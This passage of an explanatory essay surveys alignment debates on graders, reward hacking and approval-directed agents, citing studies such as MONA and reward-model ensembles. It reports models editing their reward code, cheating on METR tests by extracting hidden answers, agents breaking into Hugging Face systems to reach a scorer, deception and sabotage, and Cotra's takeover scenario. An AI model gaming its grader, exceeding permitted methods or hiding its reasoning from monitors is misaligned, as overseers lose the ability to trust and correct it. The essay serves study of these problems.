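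Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended graders more directly. He wrote that a good grader would see the finished plan, all the reasoning behind it, and perhaps the AI's whole training history. It would also reject any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match. This makes the grader harder to fool, but it doesn't answer step 3, because a capable actor could also tailor the reasoning that the grader reads.

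### Can designers do without the search?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, read Turner and Baker as saying that people shouldn't build AI that searches for high-scoring plans. He replied that this might be fine if planning turned out not to be useful, or if everyone could be persuaded not to use it. Otherwise, somebody has to work out how to get its benefits safely. Dai also worried that an AI that doesn't search for the best plan would lose to one that does.

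Turner told Christiano that he had no objection to planning and no way to get the benefits of search without the risks. He said a superintelligent value-child with bad values would still kill people. He objected only to designs that create an unnecessary problem by making the actor aim at a score. He told Dai that searching every plan is a handicap because the agent must spend effort protecting its judgement from traps the search turns up, whereas an agent that steers away from those traps can use that effort elsewhere. This is plausible for an agent that can tell where the traps are, but Turner offered no evidence about how such agents would fare in competition.

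### Where do the few plans come from?

Turner often points out that people consider only two or three plans before acting. Shah replied that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because the process that produces them may favour bad ones.

He was also puzzled by Turner's program. It keeps changing a plan as long as the predicted number of diamonds goes up, which looked to him like an ordinary search for a high score. He asked what would have to change to make it a grader-optimiser. Turner first said that only the quantity being scored would change, but later called that answer incorrect. The part that suggests plans would also be different, because past rewards have shaped it. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different ideas and also judge ideas differently. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for high grades might think of studying the grader's code,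 which would be a surprising idea for an agent rewarded for diamonds.

Shah agreed that the history matters. But the essays compare two finished agents, not the training that would produce them, so he thinks they can't show which is safer. Turner's correction strengthens this objection because it makes the difference between the two designs depend on how training went.

Dai doubted that ordinary caution is enough even for agents with decent values. Humans have such values and consider few plans at a time, yet they regularly talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a society might have to do as much thinking as one. If one idea in a million is both convincing and disastrous, someone who considers ten thousand ideas will probably never come across one, but a system that considers ten billion will come across about ten thousand. Turner raised his estimate of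 how common dangerous thoughts are, though he noted that most of Dai's cases involve other people spreading an idea for their own ends. He correctly said that Dai's point didn't affect his case against grader-optimisers, but it does weaken his case for the alternative.

### Wrong values instead of a fooled grader

Shah's main objection concerns how anyone would instil the right values. In nearly every proposal he finds promising, people supply information about what is good, and this influences which plans the AI carries out. That process can go wrong with either child. Evaluation-child may fool his mother, but her attempt to produce value-child may also fail and produce what Shah calls almost-value-child, who values difficult challenges. He signs up for harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse and worse.

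Training an agent to value diamonds carries the same risk. If the trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent, it may come to value pictures of diamonds. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with quartz instead of diamonds.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect and that Shah was treating them like a grader, in which one large error can ruin everything. Shah said he had never claimed that values must be perfect. He was worried about an agent that wants the wrong thing, because it would use all its intelligence to get it, and not about an agent that lacks a habit. He also said that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. Their examples involve different kinds of error, much like the random and systematic errors of human raters. Turner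 is right that an agent can lose many small habits and still make diamonds, but that doesn't help if its trainers keep rewarding pictures of diamonds.

Charles Foster, who had commented on Turner's drafts, argued that an agent that values diamonds needs fewer things to go right than a grader-optimiser, which must aim at the grader and also needs a grader that can withstand everything the agent can think of. Shah agreed, but thought both approaches were difficult for the same reason, which is that people can't reliably evaluate what an AI is doing. If they could, they would notice the picture of diamonds during training, and they would also have a grader that was hard to fool.

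Foster thought the key would be understanding why an AI makes its decisions. If people could do that, he would rather shape the AI's motives directly than restrain an agent that still wanted to cheat. By the end he accepted that instilling values wasn't obviously better, though he still thought it more promising, and Shah said they now largely agreed. Shah still leaned towards grader-optimisers for some purposes because people don't yet know exactly what they want an AI to value, and a grader can give higher scores to plans that help them work that out first.

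Shah and Turner didn't converge. Near the end of their exchange, Turner summarised how difficult he thought each of them considered the two approaches:

| Task | Grader-optimiser: Turner | Grader-optimiser: Shah | Instilled values: Turner | Instilled values: Shah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended motive | Very, very hard | Hard | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results once it has that motive | Extremely hard | Very hard | Hard | Hard |

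Shah didn't agree that they had resolved much. He said he still had no clear concept of "grader-optimiser" that would include approval-directed agents but leave out Turner's program.

Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* restates his position and calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He considers it unnecessary because the judge has to get less right when the aim is to instil a value. For a grader-optimiser, the judge must correctly score every plan the agent might ever think of, including plans it thinks of after it has become far more intelligent. To instil a value, trainers need to reward the right behaviour only in situations that come up during training, and only until the agent is capable enough to protect its own values.

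That is a much smaller task, but the trainers could still fail at it. Shah doubted that an agent would reliably keep its values as it grew smarter, since many people would harm themselves if they could edit their own brains. Training also tends to find the situations that the judge gets wrong. In the experiments by Williams's team, for example, the policy singled out the few susceptible users.

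## Does training on a grade produce an agent that aims at the grade?

The case against graders applies to RLHF only if training on grades produces agents that aim at the grade. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward, which encourages the assumption that training on grades must produce such agents. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this assumption confuses what the training process does with what the trained agent aims at.

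### What a reward does to a network

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers generally use for RLHF. In the simplest of them, each update follows this rule:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make an action more likely. The reward only sets the size of the step. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent that it exists.

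Suppose a cleaning robot is equally likely to bin a can or leave it on the floor. It bins the can, and its trainer presses a button that gives a reward of 1. If the robot has one adjustable score for each action and a learning rate of 1, the update raises the chance of binning the next can from 50% to 73%.

In a large network, the update strengthens whatever computation led to the action. That could be recognising rubbish and reaching for it, or thinking "binning this will earn me a reward". Turner expects the first, because a robot at the start of training knows nothing about the button. By the time it finds out, it already has habits that concern rubbish. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would be trained to keep pressing and the rubbish would stay on the floor, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone.

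Turner argues that even if training selects the agents that collect the most reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

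He is also not persuaded by proofs that certain algorithms end up with the reward-maximising policy. The proofs assume that the agent explores widely enough to discover every large reward, but many people never try cocaine, even though they would find it very rewarding.

His best evidence against his own view also comes from people. Some people care about pleasure for its own sake, and he suspects that most would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He therefore expects intelligent agents to want reward to some extent, but less than they want other things.

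### Why a capable model might learn to please the grader

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, also from 2022, Cotra expects something much closer to a grader-optimiser. She imagines a company that trains one powerful model, Alex, on human feedback across many kinds of task, from software development to novel-writing. Alex becomes capable enough to understand that people are training it and how they judge its work.

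Raters make mistakes, and her argument depends on those mistakes. A model that always does what its designers want loses reward whenever a rater wrongly prefers something else. A model that works out what the rater will reward, and does that, gets the reward every time. Suppose raters reward the wrong behaviour on 5 tasks in 100, so that doing what the designers want earns 95 points and pleasing the rater earns 100. If each round of training multiplied the odds in favour of pleasing the rater by 100/95, that tendency would grow from a 1% share to more than half after about 90 rounds. With one mistake in 200 tasks, it would take more than 900. In this simple calculation, better raters slow the process, but it stops only if they make no mistakes.

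The red-object reply applies here too. A model could get the full 100 points through separate tricks, such as flattering people in conversation and writing code that passes only the visible tests, without aiming at the grade. On familiar tasks, training rewards this model and one that does aim at the grade equally.

This reply is weaker when training covers many kinds of task, as Turner partly concedes. If there are a thousand kinds of task with a hundred attempts at each, a trick that works on only one kind gets at most a hundred chances to grow stronger. The thought "what will the grader want here?" can help on every kind, so it gets up to 100,000 chances. Turner answers that other general motives, such as wanting to do the task, benefit from variety in the same way.

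He has withdrawn another part of his argument. In 2022 he saw no more reason for an agent early in training to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. Language models, however, are trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In a note added to the essay in 2025, he accepts that RLHF may well reinforce thoughts about reward, and says that experiments have to settle the question. The two accounts are now much closer in theory. Both allow that an agent could be thinking about the grader when it receives the reward, but they disagree about how often such thoughts come to control its behaviour.

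Cotra also doubts that developers can train the problem away. Penalising Alex when it is caught cheating could make it honest, but could equally teach it to cheat only where nobody will notice. In the *Appendices* to her essay, she expects an eventual AI takeover under this kind of training even if developers test for unintended behaviour and adjust the training to remove it. She doesn't consider a takeover inevitable, because people might become worried enough to switch to another approach.

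### Does learning one trick lead to worse?

In an early test, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, 2024) trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that computed its reward. It did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. An agent that aimed mainly at reward should have done so much more often. But nobody had trained the model to edit its reward, so even a few cases mean that the gaming it had learned carried over to a more serious kind.

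Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learn to trick their reward systems can also go on to deceive people and sabotage work. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely.

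That last result makes more sense if reward strengthens whatever the model was doing at the time than if training simply teaches it to aim for high grades. A trick earns the same reward whether or not the prompt forbids it, so a model that had only learned to aim for high grades shouldn't be affected much by the wording. But a model that uses an allowed trick is following instructions, while one that uses a forbidden trick is breaking a rule, and the reward may strengthen its readiness to break rules in general.

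Research on inoculation prompting, which uses prompts that invite the unwanted behaviour during training, supports this explanation. In a separate study of the technique, Anthropic describes two related results from 2025. Tan and colleagues, who proposed the name, found that it can prevent the wider misbehaviour and can make a model learn one of two traits without the other. Azarbal and colleagues found that using such prompts during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking. In some of Anthropic's own experiments, though, the benefit shrank when training made more passes through the data. Good prompts are also hard to choose in advance, because how strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour only roughly predicted how well it would protect the model.

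These experiments favour Turner's account of how reward works, but that is not reassuring, because a model that lies and sabotages even when it isn't being graded could be harder to manage than one that aims only at a high score.

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest an intermediate possibility. They argue that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, with weaknesses of its own. This would be a general skill, which a model could use without wanting approval for its own sake. It would still be dangerous with an imperfect judge, because the model could look for flaws that no one had rewarded it for exploiting.

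### Models that reason about their scorer

By 2026, models were showing this skill in tests. In June, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run in its standard set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

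The cheating was frequent enough to make METR's measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

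METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, so at least some of its behaviour involved thinking about the test as a test. But METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't measure a fixed trait. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges instances of the model cheating on tasks.

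In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They used AI systems to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

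| Apparent motive (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to separate.

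The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and many agents recognised that they were going outside it. Their tasks were often impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they wanted the scorer to pass them anyway. This behaviour looks a lot like Alex's. The agents even wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and look for cheating, and they planned around this.

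Some agents, however, risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help others, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. Even this is ambiguous, because some of them reasoned that they had little to lose when their own chances were already close to zero. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so they couldn't say whether reward had led the agents to want high scores.

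### Scores in tests and approval from people

METR's tests didn't update GPT-5.6 Sol's weights, so passing them couldn't reinforce anything. The model may have been pursuing something that had usually come with reward during training, such as making the checks pass. Turner predicts this kind of motive, but a model that aimed at the reward itself would behave the same way if it couldn't tell a test from training.

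A model's comments about its score don't prove that it aims at the grade either. "This should get full marks" may be a loose way of saying that the work is good. The model may also be imitating how people write about AI, or pursuing the marks as a means to another goal.

Most graders in this evidence are also programs. Anthropic's study used programming environments, METR's tasks had automatic checks, and the agents in July tried to get past an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that those agents reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding anything from people, though the researchers' search could have missed clearer cases. A capable model can sometimes find and read a program's fixed rule, whereas human raters' standards are harder to discover and vary from person to person.

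Training on human approval can encourage sycophancy, but a habit of agreeing would explain that even if the model didn't care about approval. The 2026 evidence strongly supports the narrower claim that capable models sometimes work out how a scorer operates and act on that knowledge in ways that violate their instructions, but it is weak evidence that they have a stable wish for human approval.

### What would tell the two views apart?

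Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses the reward without the finished task over the finished task without the reward. Giving an agent that choice would test whether it fits the definition. The agents in July never faced the choice, because many of their tasks couldn't be done in the permitted way. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't face it either, since an honest solution to one of METR's tasks would also have passed.

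A researcher could make a model choose between answering correctly and getting a good grade by telling it that the grader has a fault and will reject the correct answer. A model trained to follow instructions might treat the grader's preference as one more instruction, so two further tests would help.

| Situation | A model with learned habits | A model that aims at the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The grader will reject the correct answer | Usually gives the correct answer | Gives the answer that the grader will accept |
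| The grader has a flaw unlike any in training | Tries its old tricks and mostly misses the flaw | Looks for the flaw and uses it |
| The model is convinced that nobody will grade the work | Carries on much as before | Stops bothering with tricks that only raise the score |

The first and third rows matter more than the second, which doesn't distinguish a wish for high grades from the general skill that Wang and colleagues describe. The pattern would also have to hold across many kinds of task, in a model that nobody had told to maximise its score. Turner now considers such a model more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one.

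All three tests assume that the model believes what the researchers tell it and isn't faking its behaviour. A model with an unrelated long-term goal might give honest-looking answers to avoid retraining. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI was able to notice and report it. METR would worry more about a later model that cheated much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, METR supports OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. Penalising thoughts about the grader could teach a model to stop writing them down, and researchers would lose one of their few ways to see what it is aiming at.

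## Is it safer to reward approved actions than good outcomes?

In 2014, Paul Christiano suggested having an overseer judge what an AI agent is about to do, instead of rewarding the agent for the outcomes. An agent rewarded for results can try any method that produces them, including interfering with how they are measured. If it needs approval for each action, it has to get its overseer to approve every step of such a scheme.

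### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give it if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur can learn to predict his ratings. In a later version of the proposal, the system sends a small share of its actions to a person for review and is trained to maximise the score the reviewer would give.

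Arthur is an approval-directed agent, which Christiano considers one kind of act-based agent. Another kind does whatever its user would tell it to do. All act-based agents choose actions based on what people want done next rather than on a distant goal.

At chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. However strong Arthur is, he can't play a brilliant move that Hugh would reject. He is still useful, because he is much cheaper and faster than Hugh.

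Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake, as well as which action is best. Suppose Arthur can drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing or take a slow detour, and he thinks Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur expects 0.99 for the bridge and 0.01 for the detour, so he risks death to save a few minutes. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to the detour and 0 to a fatal crossing, Arthur takes the detour, because 0.999 is more than the 0.99 he expects for the bridge.

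### Why actions may be easier to judge

One of Christiano's reasons is that gross errors are easy to disapprove of. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an agent considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything it contains. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might go ahead, but an agent that seeks its user's approval needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that the user would object. Christiano expects many imperfect ideas of what people want to be good enough, since nearly all of them would lead an agent to consult its user and avoid manipulating him. The user can then correct the remaining mistakes.

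Judging actions also takes less knowledge than judging outcomes. To rate a whole future, Hugh might have to compare worlds as strange to him as ours would be to the first farmers. To rate an action, he needs to know only what Arthur knows. If one of two boxes holds a diamond, Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence. The theorems of Marklund's team concern rewards that a designer fixes in advance and bases on outcomes, so they don't directly cover an overseer who judges each action as it comes up.

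Finally, people can correct mistakes along the way. If Hugh wants Arthur to shut down, shutting down gets the highest rating, even if Arthur believes he could do more good by carrying on. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's design or hand the job of overseer to someone wiser. If Hugh is tired and rates carelessly, Christiano expects Arthur to be careless rather than hostile.

These reasons are more convincing for obvious errors than for subtle ones. If Hugh slightly prefers flattery, Arthur will flatter him, and Hugh may never notice anything to correct.

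### Isn't this still maximisation?

Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating, which looks like the kind of maximisation Christiano wanted to avoid. One reader of his essay imagined a computer that shows a simulated Hugh every possible sequence of actions and carries out the one he rates highest. The highest-rated sequence would be one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it.

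Another participant replied that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences. In the earlier example with 10³⁰ possible plans, an agent that rates one action at a time considers only 300 options, ten at each of thirty moments, so it has far fewer chances to find one that Hugh badly misjudges. This advantage shrinks if a single action can be as complicated as writing a long program, because there are more possible programs than anyone could list. The same participant conceded that a long enough search would still find actions that Hugh misjudges, so Turner and Baker's argument against agents that aim at a high evaluation also applies to Arthur.

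Christiano's answer was to extend approval to the agent's thinking. Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of doing it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for Hugh's mistakes. Approval can't guide every step of Arthur's thinking, since working out what Hugh would approve of takes steps too, so at some level Arthur has to follow fixed code or simple habits.

Approval-direction is also hard to arrange if developers find their agent by a powerful search that tests how candidates behave and keeps whatever works, because such a search gives them little control over how the agent thinks. Christiano conceded that approval-direction doesn't solve this problem, but pointed out that anyone trying to give an agent particular goals has the same one. Any advantage of approval-direction therefore has to come from something else. Christiano at first thought that this kind of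 search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. He later changed his mind and made the question his main priority, because he had come to expect that developers would train advanced AI by gradient descent, which is a search of this kind.

Yudkowsky challenged the claim about gross errors. He argued that Arthur, who has to learn what Hugh approves of, might learn a rule such as "Hugh approves of whatever maximises expected utility", with a slightly wrong idea of utility. The rule could fit Hugh's ordinary judgements well and still predict, in some unusual situation, that he would approve of his own death. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, so the question is how hard it is for a predictor to detect that the prediction is wrong, or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that the error may seem obvious to us only because we are humans predicting other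 humans.

Ryan Carey thought Christiano was right about an agent that chooses among the sorts of things people normally do, but argued that an agent that searches all possible actions for the highest predicted approval is more likely to choose one that the predictor misjudges. Carey's argument is stronger, because learned reward models fail in this way under heavy optimisation.

### Which Hugh does Arthur consult?

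In 2018, the researcher Abram Demski compared approval-direction with a known fix for a simpler problem. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function might rewrite the function to always return a huge number. If the agent judges that plan by its present function, the plan scores badly, because the rewrite achieves nothing that counts under the present function. Similarly, an agent that maximises the rating Hugh will give might brainwash him. If it judges that plan by what Hugh thinks now, it will reject it, since Hugh doesn't want to be brainwashed.

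Demski raised two difficulties. The first is that a real person can't judge every plan. At one plan a second for 16 hours a day, an agent considers about 21 million plans a year. If each took a minute to check, a person would need about 350,000 hours, or 175 years of full-time work. The agent therefore needs a learned model of Hugh's judgement, which may be wrong.

The other difficulty is that Hugh may not be competent to judge an action. Suppose the agent is inventing new technology and wonders whether to explore an effect that no human has heard of. Neither the present Hugh nor an accurate imitation of him knows whether this is sensible. If he rejects whatever he doesn't understand, the agent can't invent much. If he approves it on trust, his approval no longer protects him. Christiano proposes using other AI systems to make Hugh more capable.

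### Pride as a working example

Steven Byrnes, who had debated graders with Turner, returned to the idea of approval-directed agents in March 2026. He rejects Christiano's scheme for building them, iterated distillation and amplification, in which people work with AI helpers to train the next, more capable AI. He doubts that it would ever produce very powerful systems. But he thinks the idea of approval is still viable without it, because he sees something similar in people.

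His example is Alex, who is proud of being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but as soon as Alex considers it, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, feels ashamed and drops the plan. In Demski's terms, Alex judges the plan by the opinion of a Hugh who hasn't been fooled.

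Byrnes attributes this to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothetical part of the brain's reward system that gives people a small burst of pleasure when they think of themselves as someone their idols would admire. He points out that some people stick to their principles when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when the people they love most will despise them for it, which is hard to explain as a strategy for winning approval.

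The example shows at most that an intelligent mind can work this way. Turner's evaluation-child also has a model of an admired adult in his head, but he searches it for weaknesses. Nobody knows how to train an AI to be like Alex, who doesn't do this. Alex's imagined Hugh protects him only from plans that Hugh would recognise as wrong, so if Hugh sincerely misjudges something, Alex will probably misjudge it too.

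A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. He also wondered whether brilliant people such as John von Neumann tend to choose mathematics over philosophy because others can check it. If so, humans have the competence problem too, and aren't proof that anyone can solve it. Byrnes thought admiration was only part of the reason, and that such people probably also love mathematics for itself. He offers no plan for building safe AI, and says he doesn't know whether his example solves either of Demski's problems.

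### Cutting off credit from later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a related idea in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They aimed to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had defended graders against Turner's criticism.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. If an early move makes a large reward possible ten steps on, training strengthens the early move, whether or not anyone understands why it helped. MONA removes this link. Each action earns

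immediate reward + the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later,

and training ignores what actually happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The simplest test, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can score with both boxes if it first pushes one in front of the camera to block its view.

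Suppose pushing one box straight into the hole takes 5 steps and earns 0.95 points, while blocking the camera and scoring twice takes 15 steps and earns 1.85. Under MONA, the overseer forecasts how many more points the agent would earn if it finished the job as intended. After a step towards the hole, 4 steps remain and the forecast is 0.96. After a step towards the camera, 6 steps remain and the forecast is 0.94.

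| First step | Credit under ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | 0.95 | −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95 |
| Towards the camera | 1.85 | −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93 |

MONA doesn't credit the first step with the extra point for the second box, so the agent no longer gains by taking the detour. This works even if the overseer doesn't know that the camera can be blocked, as long as he sees no benefit in the detour. But if the agent were already one push away from the second point, with the camera blocked, MONA would still reward the push.

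### What happened in the tests

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data Farquhar's team released, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ended up hacking 91.5% of the time and doing the job as intended 7.7% of the time. The agent trained with MONA and perfect forecasts never hacked and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar's team also used MONA to train an agent that always hacked at the start, and the agent stopped hacking. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to hack and doesn't merely stop the agent from discovering how.

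In the other two experiments, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests and for the share of the tests that its program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorts. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't seen. The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

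In the other language task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a miss, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about that. The ordinary model scored higher because it had learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones with the same finances, and to base its decisions on that tone. A second model that monitored the summaries found almost nothing to penalise.

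In the language tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back training passed the credit, so the comparison isolates the effect of that difference. It is still narrow, because the researchers designed each task to contain a multi-step hack, and two steps are very few compared with the number agents now take in their work.

### The cost of staying understandable

An overseer who approves only actions whose value they can foresee will reject some excellent ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar's team say MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have predicted its value.

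An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the forecasts correctly give the reward that the overseer would collect if he took over after the action. The agent then picks the action that leads to the best result if the overseer takes over afterwards. The overseer's own choice is among the options, so the agent never does worse than he would, and it does better whenever another option is better. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for every starting position. The guarantee covers only measured reward, so if the reward is flawed, earning more of it may not mean a better outcome.

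The team don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect developers to be able to detect and fix those systems' reward hacks. They wrote this in January 2025, and the later break-in at Hugging Face makes that expectation look less safe.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. A model can flatter the user in one reply, or write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. MONA agents still have an incentive to make the overseer think an action is better than it is. Developers can shorten the steps until an overseer can judge each one reliably, but a very capable agent might do serious harm in one short step. MONA also only stops this stage of training from rewarding a long hack, so a model could still plan one for some other reason, such as a habit it picked up earlier.

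### Forecasts and hindsight

The overseer's forecast must not depend on what the action actually leads to. In the loan task, Farquhar's team tried replacing the forecast with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. They then rewarded the summary based on the result. The model soon learned to hint at nationality in a way that the fixed copy picked up, and the hack returned. A skilled forecaster could cause the same problem. A trader in a prediction market might spot the hidden hint, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the summary.

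This conflicts with the suggestion that raters wait for results before judging. Hindsight can reveal delayed harm, but it also rewards an agent for anything it does to make the results look better. For systems more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues prefer that raters forecast results, and they would deal with flattery and other single-step hacks by giving raters better help. Relying on forecasts seems right where an agent can influence how its results look, as it could in all three of their tests. Where it can't, refusing to look at results discards good evidence.

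Real overseers' forecasts will also contain mistakes. In Camera Dropbox, adding random noise to the forecasts made the agent less reliable. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance, but planning too far ahead brought the hacking back. Heath also tried forecasts learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack, and Heath used the difference between the two estimates as the reward. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely gets any box into the hole has little chance to cheat, so this result is almost no evidence of safety. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the hacking.

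## Can the reward model itself be hardened?

A reward model usually supplies the score, whether training rewards outcomes or approved actions. A better reward model can raise the peak in real quality, which makes the best policy better, or delay it, which lets developers train for longer before quality drops. A delay alone mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop, because it gives them a margin of safety. Neither change guarantees that quality will stay acceptable if training continues past the new peak.

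### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If they make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them probably won't fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
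- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance measures how much the models disagree

The table applies these rules to invented scores from four models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Four scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.30 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| Fools one model | 2.9, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| Fools all four | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

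Given only the first two answers, the mean ranks the wrong one higher because a single very high score raises that answer's average. The other two rules rank the honest answer higher. But if the third answer is available, it ranks first under all three rules.

The scores also need a common zero point. Training depends only on the differences between scores, so one model might score everything 100 points lower than the others. That model would then always give the lowest score, and the other three would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

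Coste's team used Gao's set-up, with five small reward models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate. They then applied best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per question, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Over this range, the gold score never declined under the worst-case and variance rules. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. These figures compare final scores, so they combine any increase in the peak score with the decline that the ensembles avoided.

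Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality.

### Mistakes that every member shares

Coste's five models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for reward training, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether changing only this seed gives enough variety. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds. They trained each as a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

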